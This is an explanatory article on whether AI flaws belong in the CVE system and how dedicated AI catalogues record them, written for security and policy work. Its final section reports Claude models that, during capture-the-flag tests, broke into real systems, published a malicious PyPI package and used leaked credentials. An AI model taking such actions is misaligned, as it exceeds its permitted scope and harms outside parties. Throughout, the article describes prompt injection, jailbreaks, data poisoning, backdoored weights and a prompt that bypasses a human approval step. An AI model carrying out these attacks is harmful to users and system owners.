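# Cataloguing AI vulnerabilities: CVE, dedicated AI databases and the dispute over what counts

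## What is CVE, and what did the 2023 CSET–Stanford report say about putting AI flaws in it?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has its own identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788, which combines a year with a serial number. The list names flaws but does not rank them. It grew from 1,500 entries in 1999, its first year, to about 140,000 in August 2020, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020).

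The CVE list was developed around conventional software, and researchers have argued since about 2020 over whether it can also hold flaws in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A programming error in TensorFlow, a library for building AI models, is an ordinary software flaw, and such errors already receive CVE identifiers. Flaws in trained models are harder to handle because there is often no faulty line of code to correct. An AI vulnerability is a set of conditions in an AI system, either in the model or in how it interacts with other components, that lets someone violate a security policy. "AI flaw" is a wider term that also covers biased, unsafe or unreliable behaviour that does not breach security.

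### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

A record starts when someone, often an independent researcher, finds a flaw. Under the usual norm, coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately and waits to publish until a fix exists or a deadline has passed. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers, then gives the flaw a number and adds a description and references. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* describes this sequence, which ends with publication on the CVE website.

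CNAs are mostly suppliers or experienced security organisations. NIST, the US standards agency, says they volunteer, pay no fee and sign no contract. Each works within a defined scope. Microsoft and Red Hat, for instance, can assign identifiers only to flaws in their own products, according to *What is CVE?* from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates disclosures between finders and suppliers. If a supplier has no CNA, MITRE, the non-profit organisation that leads the programme, usually assigns the identifier as "CNA of last resort". Suppliers therefore have a large say in what counts as a vulnerability in their own products.

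A new record typically reaches the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, within an hour. Analysts there can add product names, a weakness type and a severity score. The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake. One CWE entry is "buffer overflow", in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and any number of CVE records can be examples of it. The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how badly a successful attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

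NIST aimed to analyse every record until April 2026, when it dropped that goal after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now automatically adds details only for flaws that are listed in a federal catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, or that affect critical software or software the federal government uses, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Other new records are labelled "Not Scheduled", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and NIST no longer routinely issues its own score when the CNA has supplied one.

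A shared identifier lets finders, suppliers and customers be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and it lets software do much of the checking. A scanner that finds a web server running Apache version 2.2.31 can match that version to CVE-2017-9788 and prompt the owner to upgrade. Identifiers also matter for regulation. Spring and colleagues noted that when US government rules require patching "all known vulnerabilities", people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", and the NVD accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Many real flaws never get one, including wrongly set file permissions on a particular organisation's server.

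### The main attacks on AI systems

*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper by Dempsey and Grotto from November 2021, describes the attacks that researchers had studied most. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a working model gets it wrong; one team changed a single pixel per image and fooled three image-recognition models on 64% to 72% of the images tested. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model legitimate queries until the answers are enough to build a copy, which can then be used to test evasion attacks. In training-data inference, the attacker uncovers private information from the training set, either by reconstructing examples or by working out whether a particular record was in it.

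Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The text might be a command hidden in a web page that the model has to summarise. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse.

### Two earlier attempts at the question

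In a 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC used a thought experiment to ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They ran the experiment once for algorithms and once for trained models.

For algorithms, the team used a real example, a CERT/CC note warning that an attacker can force misclassifications from any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The note had no CVE identifier, but there was some precedent for giving it one, since CVE already had an entry for a weakness in MD5, a cryptographic algorithm. The team checked the note against the assignment rules then in force (the current version is the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*) and found that it qualified. Under those rules, it would get a single identifier covering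 the algorithm, not one per affected product, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent.

Several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts disliked that result. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no obvious supplier to assess the report or maintain a fix. Some models trained this way never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also have policies requiring them to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the only known remedy was to add other layers of protection around the model. These analysts thought the problem belonged in CWE, as a type of weakness. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which for an algorithm with countless uses might be a car crash, so the flaw scored the maximum of 10.0. The authors suspected the scoring system was at fault.

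Trained models looked more like products, since they have versions and are sometimes used for years. One example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two published person-detection models. An identifier for those two models could come with specific advice, such as enforcing a dress code or switching to infrared cameras. But every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new release would have open CVE entries from the start. The authors worried that researchers might respond by sharing fewer models. They were less worried about the number of records, expecting at most several hundred of this kind a year, compared with the 20,000 identifiers assigned in 2019.

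The report makes no firm recommendation. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what an identifier is for. An unfixable flaw can have one if the identifier is a name that helps people talk about a problem, but if it works in practice as an order to patch, it creates an obligation that no one can meet.

Dempsey and Grotto argued that AI vulnerabilities already fit within existing disclosure practice, because attacks on AI compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability just as other attacks do. They opposed treating AI as a separate policy area, although Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, added that policies should mention AI explicitly for now, since many people might not realise it was included. They were "uncertain" whether CVE and CVSS could be adapted, though numbering AI flaws seemed more feasible to them than scoring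 them. They wrote that organisations could start handling reports of AI flaws without waiting for numbers or scores, but that automating the response would be difficult without identifiers.

### The 2022 workshop and its answer

Two university groups, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, held a workshop in July 2022 on how AI vulnerabilities relate to conventional ones. Participants included industry staff who defend systems or test AI by attacking it, academics in adversarial machine learning, lawyers, and government officials responsible for AI oversight. Staff from Microsoft, NVIDIA, MITRE, OpenAI and Meta attended. Musser, Spring and 15 colleagues published the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, in April 2023. Most participants supported its recommendations, though not necessarily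 every author did. Spring and Dempsey both helped to organise the workshop and write the report, so the report is better read as a continuation of their earlier work than as an independent check on it.

The report identified four ways in which AI vulnerabilities differ from those in traditional software.

**Origin.** An AI vulnerability generally arises from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes it hard to predict before training is complete. A buffer overflow sits in identifiable code, but Spring and colleagues could not point to any lines that a developer should change to address the T-shirt pattern.

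Patching a model may mean retraining it, which is expensive and may worsen its performance on ordinary inputs. Sometimes no patch is feasible. For example, most machine-learning libraries prepare images by default with functions that leave models open to evasion attacks. Safer functions exist, but a model trained with the default ones cannot easily switch without substantial retraining. Retraining also offers little assurance that new vulnerabilities will not appear.

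Some organisations update their models continuously with new data, so a vulnerability may disappear quickly. Others run locally adjusted versions of one central model on many devices, and an attack that works on one version may fail on another. Both practices are awkward for CVE because its records usually identify a flaw by the product versions it affects.

It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. The 2023 CSET–Stanford report gives the example of someone wearing sunglasses, which makes facial recognition harder, as a case where an attack is hard to tell from neutral or even expected behaviour. CVE usually handles such ambiguity by deferring to the product's owner, but that may not help much when one company owns the underlying model, another owns the adapted version, and a third holds a patent on the training algorithm.

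Participants accepted that these differences might complicate matters, but did not think them strong enough to justify a separate set of processes for AI. Recommendation 1.2 asks researchers, security practitioners and AI organisations to "actively experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to cover AI vulnerabilities", and the accompanying text names CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure. Participants agreed that these mechanisms were "likely broad enough" for many types of AI vulnerability. The report also cautioned organisations against handing AI vulnerabilities to existing security teams without extra training and resources. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) later proposed a dedicated process for machine-learning flaws, including those unrelated to security.

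The report clearly favors existing systems, but it recommends only experimenting with them. It does not specify how a CNA should decide which model a record covers or when that record can be closed.

In Recommendation 2.1, the report urges organisations that deploy AI to set up trusted arrangements for sharing information about the threats and attacks they observe, from informal meetings to a formal repository. Organisations rarely disclose attacks on their AI systems, and several participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges of information. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and MITRE's ATLAS case studies already existed, but companies have reasons not to publicise attacks on themselves. A confidential exchange would complement CVE by covering threats and attacks that a public list of flaws is not designed to record.

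### Secrecy when there is no patch

In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps a vulnerability private for a while so that the supplier can produce a fix. Dempsey and Grotto had already pointed out that for many AI vulnerabilities the supplier may have no fix, however long the finder waits. Participants at the workshop drew opposite conclusions from this, which Musser and colleagues recorded in an endnote.

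One participant suggested that unpatchable vulnerabilities might call for more secrecy, because publishing them helps attackers while users have no patch to install. Another argued for less secrecy, saying that users should learn about the inherent weaknesses of systems they depend on in time to take their own precautions. This participant added that keeping a flaw secret temporarily is worthwhile mainly because it encourages patches, so it isn't justified when no patch is coming. The participants did not agree on whether or how to change the basic process.

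The second argument is stronger where users can act on the information, for example by adding a human check or withdrawing the system from a risky task. It is weaker where a working exploit would help attackers at once and users have no practical alternative. An earlier CSET brief, *Securing AI*, argued that disclosures should make more effort to include exploits, partly because laboratory attacks often ignored real-world obstacles such as gaining access to the system. The 2023 report called for transparency about high-risk AI systems, but many participants stressed that this should not mean publishing every vulnerability.

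### The starting point in September 2022

The CSET–Stanford report cites only one known CVE entry that discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, a case involving Proofpoint's email filter, based on a check of the NVD in September 2022. The count depends on what qualifies as a machine-learning vulnerability. A year earlier, Dempsey and Grotto had counted "several" identifiers for machine-learning-related vulnerabilities, but their examples included flaws in TensorFlow and other supporting software. Spring and colleagues had also pointed to a possible second case, CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID. Apple said that it had fixed the problem by improving Face ID's machine-learning models, but released no details.

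## Which AI flaws qualify for a CVE identifier?

An AI flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier if it meets the same definition as any other software vulnerability. The current definition is in version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). On 5 August 2026 the CVE Board, which governs the programme, agreed to hold a two-week vote on that version (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). It approved the rules on 20 August, and they took effect on 25 August.

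The definition describes a vulnerability as an instance of "one or more weaknesses in a Product that ...", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". This second part is broader, and much of the argument about AI depends on how broadly people read it. For example, an attacker who makes an email assistant send its user's messages to strangers has plainly violated an implicit policy, even if nobody wrote that policy down.

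CNAs may not assign or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology involved, and the rule lists AI and machine learning among its examples. The CVE Program introduced this rule in 2024, in version 4.0 of the CNA rules. A flaw must still have a security impact, which excludes most cases of bias or simple inaccuracy.

Two further rules favour assignment. CNAs should assign an identifier to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, so they should not refuse one because nobody can patch the model. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under a common name.

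### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If a supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. But once a flaw is public, if the supplier refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

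Finders who have kept a flaw private have to go through the dispute process if the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability. Version 4.2.0 removed that step for cases in which the supplier accepts the vulnerability but declines to assign it an identifier. The procedure still gives finders more leverage after publication than before, which is awkward when attackers could exploit an AI flaw immediately and nobody can yet fix it.

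The parties to a dispute should first try to settle it themselves. If that fails, they follow a formal policy, whose second version took effect in July 2025, according to the *CNA Rules* page of the vulnerability database VulDB. A contested record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that board members disagreed in October 2025 about records that remain disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final ruling, while others preferred to leave both views on the record and let users judge.

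In January 2026, the Board reviewed a case in which a supplier did not regard a reported issue in open-source software as a vulnerability. A second CNA disputed this on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. According to CVE Program minutes, participants explained that the 72-hour period is meant to start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, and admitted that the wording is misleading. That determination is usually the hard part for AI flaws, so the deadline may offer finders little protection.

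### Unclear suppliers and changing models

The rules assume that a product has an identifiable supplier. Suppose one company releases a base model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose), and a third builds a customer-service application on the result. An attacker then gets the application to reveal customer records. The cause could be in any of the three companies' products or in the way those products interact.

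For conventional software, CNAs assign one identifier when several products share the same vulnerable code, and separate identifiers when the products do not share it or the CNA is unsure. This test is hard to apply to models because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A fine-tuned model therefore differs from its base model, and a flaw in the base model may persist, disappear or change.

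The Board has faced a similar problem with forks, which are separately maintained copies of a program. In June 2025 a representative of HeroDevs, a software company and CNA, described flaws in a fork of a platform that its original owner no longer maintained. Attackers were exploiting the flaws, but CVE did not list them because the CNA responsible for the original did not recognise forks. CVE Program minutes record a debate over whether to issue new identifiers or add information to the original records, and one working group leaned towards treating the fork as a distinct product. If CNAs applied the same approach to fine-tuned models, a single inherited flaw could produce many records, since a popular open model may have thousands of descendants.

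Hosted models raise a different difficulty because the supplier can change the model at any time, and the customer has nothing to install and often no version number to check. According to CVE Program notes from August 2024, some AI services change at least daily. Board members suggested starting from what the programme already did for cloud services.

A CVE record can identify an affected product by date as well as by version, and records that cover only hosted products must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft began an initiative in June 2024 to issue identifiers for cloud flaws that require no action from customers, and Google later followed with "No Action" CVEs, according to CVE Program notes from December 2024. Customers have nothing to patch in these cases, but the record can help them work out whether their data was exposed before the fix.

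Suppliers have considerable discretion over which flaws receive a CVE identifier. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if it requires other parties to act or assess their risk. If a supplier decides that neither applies and corrects its model without announcing the fix, there may never be a public record of the flaw.

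### The CVE AI Working Group

In April 2024, the CVE Board commissioned a blog post on the programme's position on AI, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). The post was out by August, and the Board described it as the first of a planned series on which AI-related vulnerabilities were in scope and where people should take other problems.

By then an informal group was collecting cases that CNAs had found difficult. The group considered ordinary vulnerabilities in AI tools straightforward, but was less sure whether poor output could ever deserve an identifier, or what to do when an organisation applies a model trained on medical conditions to business questions. The Board had never voted to create the group and asked for a charter so that it could hold that vote. That December one Board member called for urgency, warning that outside organisations might otherwise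 define CVE's scope for AI.

In January 2025 the group reported on a survey in which its members had described specific cases where they would assign an identifier. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program notes, which contain no breakdown. The respondents had chosen to work on the question and had the same rules, so the rules alone evidently did not settle which flaws qualify. The group then clarified its vocabulary, including the differences between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters.

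The group next drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, and showed it to the Board on 1 October 2025. It concentrated on prompt injection and on deserialisation bugs, in which software runs hidden code while unpacking a model file. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, and far fewer in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

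The programme does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so CNAs still decide AI cases under the general rules. The draft's emphasis on applications is the best indication of where the programme is heading.

### NVIDIA's argument for keeping models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest public case for that emphasis. NVIDIA makes AI chips and also publishes frameworks and models, so the outcome of the dispute affects which CVEs others can file against its products.

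NVIDIA sorts most proposed model CVEs into three categories. Some are vulnerabilities in the application or framework around the model, such as careless handling of user sessions. Others are supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights or a compromised repository, which NVIDIA would mostly track by checking where files come from and whether anyone has altered them. The rest are statistical behaviours, including bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA does not count these behaviours as vulnerabilities and wants application designers to guard against them.

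It then proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA almost always answers no to both. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, probe it for training data or feed it misleading inputs, so giving each model an identifier would only repeat that models are open to known kinds of attack.

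NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses a poorly protected application to extract data from a database bit by bit. The database answers each query as designed, so the fault lies with the application that passed on unsafe queries, and the application should receive the identifier. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to a model that reveals training data or misreads an altered image. In its view, the model is performing inference as designed, and the application has failed to control access or detect malicious queries.

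NVIDIA allows one exception, for model weights produced when someone deliberately poisons the training data to plant a backdoor. It calls these weights a "discrete, trackable artifact" that may warrant an identifier, but adds that supply-chain checks will often be the better tool.

### The case for naming flaws in models

NVIDIA's argument about noise is persuasive, since a separate record for every model that an altered image can fool would give users almost no useful information. Its reading of the rules is less persuasive. NVIDIA paraphrases the definition as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out implicit security policies. It also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the rules CNAs are supposed to assign identifiers even when there is no fix.

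The SQL comparison also has a weak point. Database developers can keep commands separate from data, which lets an application's owner repair the fault, but language models offer no equivalent. The entry for prompt injection in CWE, the list of weakness types, attributes the problem to models being designed to treat all instructions as legitimate. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry kept by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, adds that a model often has no way to tell which language in a prompt is malicious. The application's owner can limit the damage but can't remove the part of the cause that lies in the model.

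There is also a practical argument for names. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, points out that when researchers each describe a data-poisoning method differently, defenders find it harder to write detections, design mitigations and set deadlines for repairs. Zafran argues that the lack of "CVE-like identifiers" for AI-specific problems delays the whole process from discovery to fix. This argument supports shared names of some kind, which a scheme separate from CVE could also supply.

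Others who want better tracking are also cautious about CVE. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places model poisoning and evasion outside CVE's scope, but calls for linking existing vulnerability-sharing arrangements with newer efforts to catalogue AI risks. Kian and Ferguson (2025), in *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, a talk for the research organisation RAND, examined whether existing frameworks could adapt to flaws in models or entirely new ones were needed.

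The best examples in favor of model-level identifiers involve particular models, as NVIDIA's second question requires. An identifier for the T-shirt pattern in Spring and colleagues' thought experiment would have covered two named models and come with advice for their users. The Proofpoint entry shows that CVE has already accepted at least one flaw in a deployed model.

A model-level record would also need stronger evidence than a single bad answer. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) argues that issues in machine-learning models must meet thresholds of statistical validity. A useful record might therefore give the model version, the test conditions and how often the failure occurred. With that information, a customer could choose another version or add a safeguard even if the developer never issued a fix.

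### Five cases

**Code execution when PyTorch loads a model file.** This is the easiest case. PyTorch is a widely used framework for building and running models. CVE-2025-32434 covers a flaw that let a malicious model file run code on the computer loading it, even with a loading option that was supposed to accept only weights. The record works as it would for any other library, because it has a named product, an obvious security impact and a fixed version, 2.6.0. The identifier belongs to PyTorch and not to the malicious file, because the rules forbid CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. NVIDIA also attributes this kind of flaw to the framework, noting that a safer file format or a different framework removes the risk without changing the model.

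**Prompt injection flaws that leak data** also qualify when they cross a clear security boundary. One GitLab record, which CIRCL lists under CWE-1427, describes a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). The flaw affected versions from 16.0 until GitLab fixed it in the 17.6, 17.7 and 17.8 series. GitLab had promised that private issues would stay private, and customers could upgrade, so the CNA did not have to decide whether the underlying language model was defective.

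CVE-2025-32711 covers the same kind of flaw in a hosted product. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work files and email, disclose information. Microsoft fixed the service itself, so customers had nothing to install.

CWE-1427 gives CNAs a standard label for the underlying weakness, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, according to CIRCL. Amazon, acting as its own CNA, used the label in August 2026 for a flaw in its Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building AI agents. According to GCVE, another public vulnerability database, a crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code before it runs. Fixing such a flaw closes one route into one product but leaves the general weakness in place, so the same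 assistant may receive several identifiers over the years.

A jailbreak that only makes a chat model produce forbidden text would probably not receive a CVE identifier. The attacker breaks the developer's content policy but gains no access to anyone's data and does not disrupt the service, so there may be no security impact. The rule on bypassing defences is a second obstacle. Version 4.0 made an exception if a product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern but failed to. Under version 4.2.0, CNAs should not count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

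Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to fit that description of an imperfect technique, although the rule does not mention jailbreaks. A finder could reply that a defence is fundamentally ineffective if a simple prompt reliably defeats it. The answer changes if the model controls tools, because a jailbreak that makes an agent open another customer's files has an ordinary security impact. The CNA could then assign an identifier to the application that gave the agent access.

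A CNA may assign an identifier to a backdoored weight file but does not have to. The rules allow CNAs to treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious. Backdoors and similar supply-chain compromises are the rules' examples. Suppose an attacker replaces a popular public model with a copy that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. The file is identifiable, the behaviour is reproducible, and users can delete the file and download a clean one. An identifier would help them find out whether they have the bad copy, which is why even NVIDIA accepts this case in principle.

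CNAs should not assign CVE identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, and must not assign them to vulnerabilities that someone built deliberately for education or research. A backdoored model that stays in a laboratory therefore does not get one. Bias or errors that enter a model through poor-quality data, without any attacker, would fall outside NVIDIA's exception.

**Adversarial examples as a class**, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, may not qualify for a CVE identifier. CERT/CC's note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, VU#425163, never received one, and NVIDIA would refuse to assign one because the issue is not unique to any model. The CVE rules are less clear. They require every record to name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, and gradient descent is a method, not a product. But they also cite CVE-2004-2761, the entry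 for the MD5 hash algorithm, as an example of how advances in computing power can create a vulnerability.

If a CNA did accept the class, the number of identifiers would depend on whether a secure training method exists, which research has not settled. When products inherit a flaw from shared functionality, the CNA must assign a single identifier if there is no secure way to use that functionality. If there is a secure way, or the CNA is unsure, it should assign a separate identifier to each known vulnerable implementation. Spring and colleagues' answer of one identifier therefore holds only as long as no secure training method exists. A reliable defence would increase the number of records, because every model trained without it would have a flaw that its supplier could have avoided.

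## What do the dedicated AI databases record that CVE does not?

CVE records describe security flaws in products. They mostly leave out attack methods, harmful events, and behaviour that is biased or unreliable but not insecure. Three public catalogues record these for AI. MITRE ATLAS describes how attackers target AI systems, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest to CVE because its entries describe flaws, but it also accepts flaws unrelated to security.

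### MITRE ATLAS

According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the security-training company CyberDefenders, MITRE runs ATLAS, which began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a collaboration with Microsoft and others. It took its present name in 2021.

ATLAS contains attack techniques, such as building a copy of someone else's model, and groups them by the attacker's aim at each stage. It also contains case studies, each of which describes one attack from start to finish and links each step to a technique. The same technique can therefore appear in many case studies involving unrelated products.

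In September 2022, Musser and colleagues found 15 attack examples in ATLAS. It had 33 case studies by autumn 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The security-certification body EC-Council gives a more recent total of 57, along with 170 techniques and 35 mitigations. Some of the growth reflects the spread of AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. The autumn 2025 release included techniques for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and for sending data out through its tools.

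Some of the case studies are exercises that researchers carried out, so their number is not a count of criminal attacks. EC-Council nevertheless calls them "real-world" cases, and CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems. In the 2022 collection, Musser and colleagues found only one attack outside a research setting that matched a type studied in adversarial machine learning. That attack poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users. MITRE has since added maturity levels that separate techniques shown to be feasible in research, those demonstrated on realistic systems and those that attackers have used.

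Anyone can propose a case study for ATLAS, but Musser and colleagues expected it to undercount attacks severely because victims have reasons to avoid publicity. MITRE tried to address this in October 2024 with an AI Incident Sharing scheme, in which organisations submit reports privately and contributors receive anonymised data. The scheme resembles the trusted exchange that the workshop report recommended, but outsiders cannot see the submissions or judge how useful they are.

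ATLAS remained active in 2026. In February, Sundar (2026) announced an investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent. In May, MITRE (2026) described work on faster reporting and on software that lets defenders rehearse attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. CyberDefenders lists a new ATLAS release later that month.

A defender can use ATLAS to plan tests or decide what to monitor. It is less useful for checking whether a particular installation is safe, because its case studies are not maintained lists of affected versions and fixes. ATLAS is also built around attacks, so a model that harms someone when no one has attacked it has no obvious place there.

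### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database to index "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems. Each entry covers an event and lists the alleged developer, the organisation that deployed the system and whoever suffered the harm. It also collects news articles and other public reports about the event.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, where it enters a review queue. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the database as a "crowd-sourced repository of media reports". Because it relies on media reports, readers can easily check where a claim came from, but incidents that never become public are usually missing. The one exception is "variants", events with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. Editors can group these under the original entry even if nobody has reported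 them elsewhere.

Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, which roughly indicates the database's size. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident numbers between May and July, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for the previous November to January.

The increase may not mean that harm became more common. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, the editors searched for earlier local cases that the international press had missed. Many of the new entries therefore came from searching older reporting.

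Only a small part of the database concerns attacks on AI. The May to July batch included 27 entries on scams and impersonation and 25 on political influence operations, in which people mostly used AI against others. Another 11 involved agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. In one of these, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden text meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.

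Real attacks on AI were harder to find in September 2022. At that time, the database had four incidents labelled "Deliberate or expected", and Musser and colleagues considered only one of them, a data-poisoning case, a clear example of attackers manipulating an AI system. The others were the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", a blockchain security case and a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes. The 11 entries from 2026 can't be compared directly with the 2022 incidents, because they come from one three-month batch and a broader category. Still, the Grok and Galileu cases show that prompt injection now happens outside the laboratory.

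### The AI Vulnerability Database

AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, another non-profit. It separates vulnerabilities, which describe a general way an AI system can fail, from reports, which give evidence of a particular failure. Contributors submit entries, and AVID's editors review them.

The taxonomy of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has three main domains: security, ethics and performance. AVID also records the stage of development at which a problem arises, from planning to deployment. One early entry describes gender bias in the way BERT, a language model from Google, completed sentences. That flaw would not qualify for a CVE identifier, but an employer thinking of using BERT to screen job applications would want to know about it.

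AVID seems to be much smaller than the other collections. Its entry on the Proofpoint attack, published at the end of March 2023, is numbered V009 for that year. An AVID entry also carries less weight than a CVE identifier, since regulations and patching policies do not generally require anyone to act on it.

### One attack in several catalogues

The Proofpoint attack, recorded as CVE-2019-20634, shows how much the records can differ. Proofpoint's email filter scored messages to identify spam and left the scores in the email headers. Researchers used these scores to train a copy of the filter's model. They studied the copy to learn which features earned a good score, and wrote malicious emails that passed the real filter.

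The short description in MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* covers the attack and identifies the product as affected "through 2019-09-08", but the record's fields for supplier, product and version all contain "n/a". A scanner that relied on those fields would find nothing to match. The record links to Proofpoint's advisory and to the researchers' code.

The severity score is 3.7 out of 10, or low. It reflects no loss of integrity and a small loss of confidentiality, because the headers leak information about the model. That is a defensible reading of CVSS, but it leaves out the attacker's next step, getting malicious emails into people's inboxes. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the NVD entry, adds the weakness type "Incorrect Comparison", which poorly describes copying a model from its outputs.

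ATLAS records the attack as a case study. PromptRiskDB's copy, *ProofPoint Evasion*, lists five steps and five techniques, credits researchers at Silent Break Security and labels the attack an exercise. A defender can learn from it that the attack had several stages and could have been stopped at any of them, for instance by removing the scores from the headers.

AVID (2023) repeats much of the ATLAS description and places the flaw in the security domain, at the deployment stage. Its specific label, "Adversarial Example", fits the final emails but not the copying that made them possible. The developer field is blank, and the entry has no severity score, affected version or fix.

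| | CVE and NVD | ATLAS | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Up to 8 September 2019, in the description | Not given | Not given |
| Severity | 3.7, low | Not given | Not given |
| Classification | Incorrect Comparison | Five attack techniques | Security, Adversarial Example |
| Account of the attack | Short summary | Five steps | Short summary |
| Who carried it out | Not named | Silent Break Security | "ML researchers" |

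The AI Incident Database is a poor fit for this case, because researchers were demonstrating a weakness and the other records identify no victim. If criminals had used the same method to deliver ransomware to a hospital, the event would have belonged in the database, but the CVE record would not have needed to change.

The records are at least linked. AVID and ATLAS both cite the CVE identifier, and the CVE record has linked to the ATLAS case since October 2024. A reader who starts with any of the three can reach the supplier's advisory and the detailed account of the attack within a few clicks.

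### Incidents without an attacker

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. No outsider had manipulated the models. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

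In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional one.

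None of this fits well in CVE. The open internet connection was a mistake in particular test environments, much like wrongly set permissions on one organisation's server. If a model had escaped through a bug in a sandbox product that other people use, that bug could have received an identifier. The models' behaviour is harder to classify. Anthropic found that they pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Those tendencies are dangerous, but nobody exploited them to violate a security policy.

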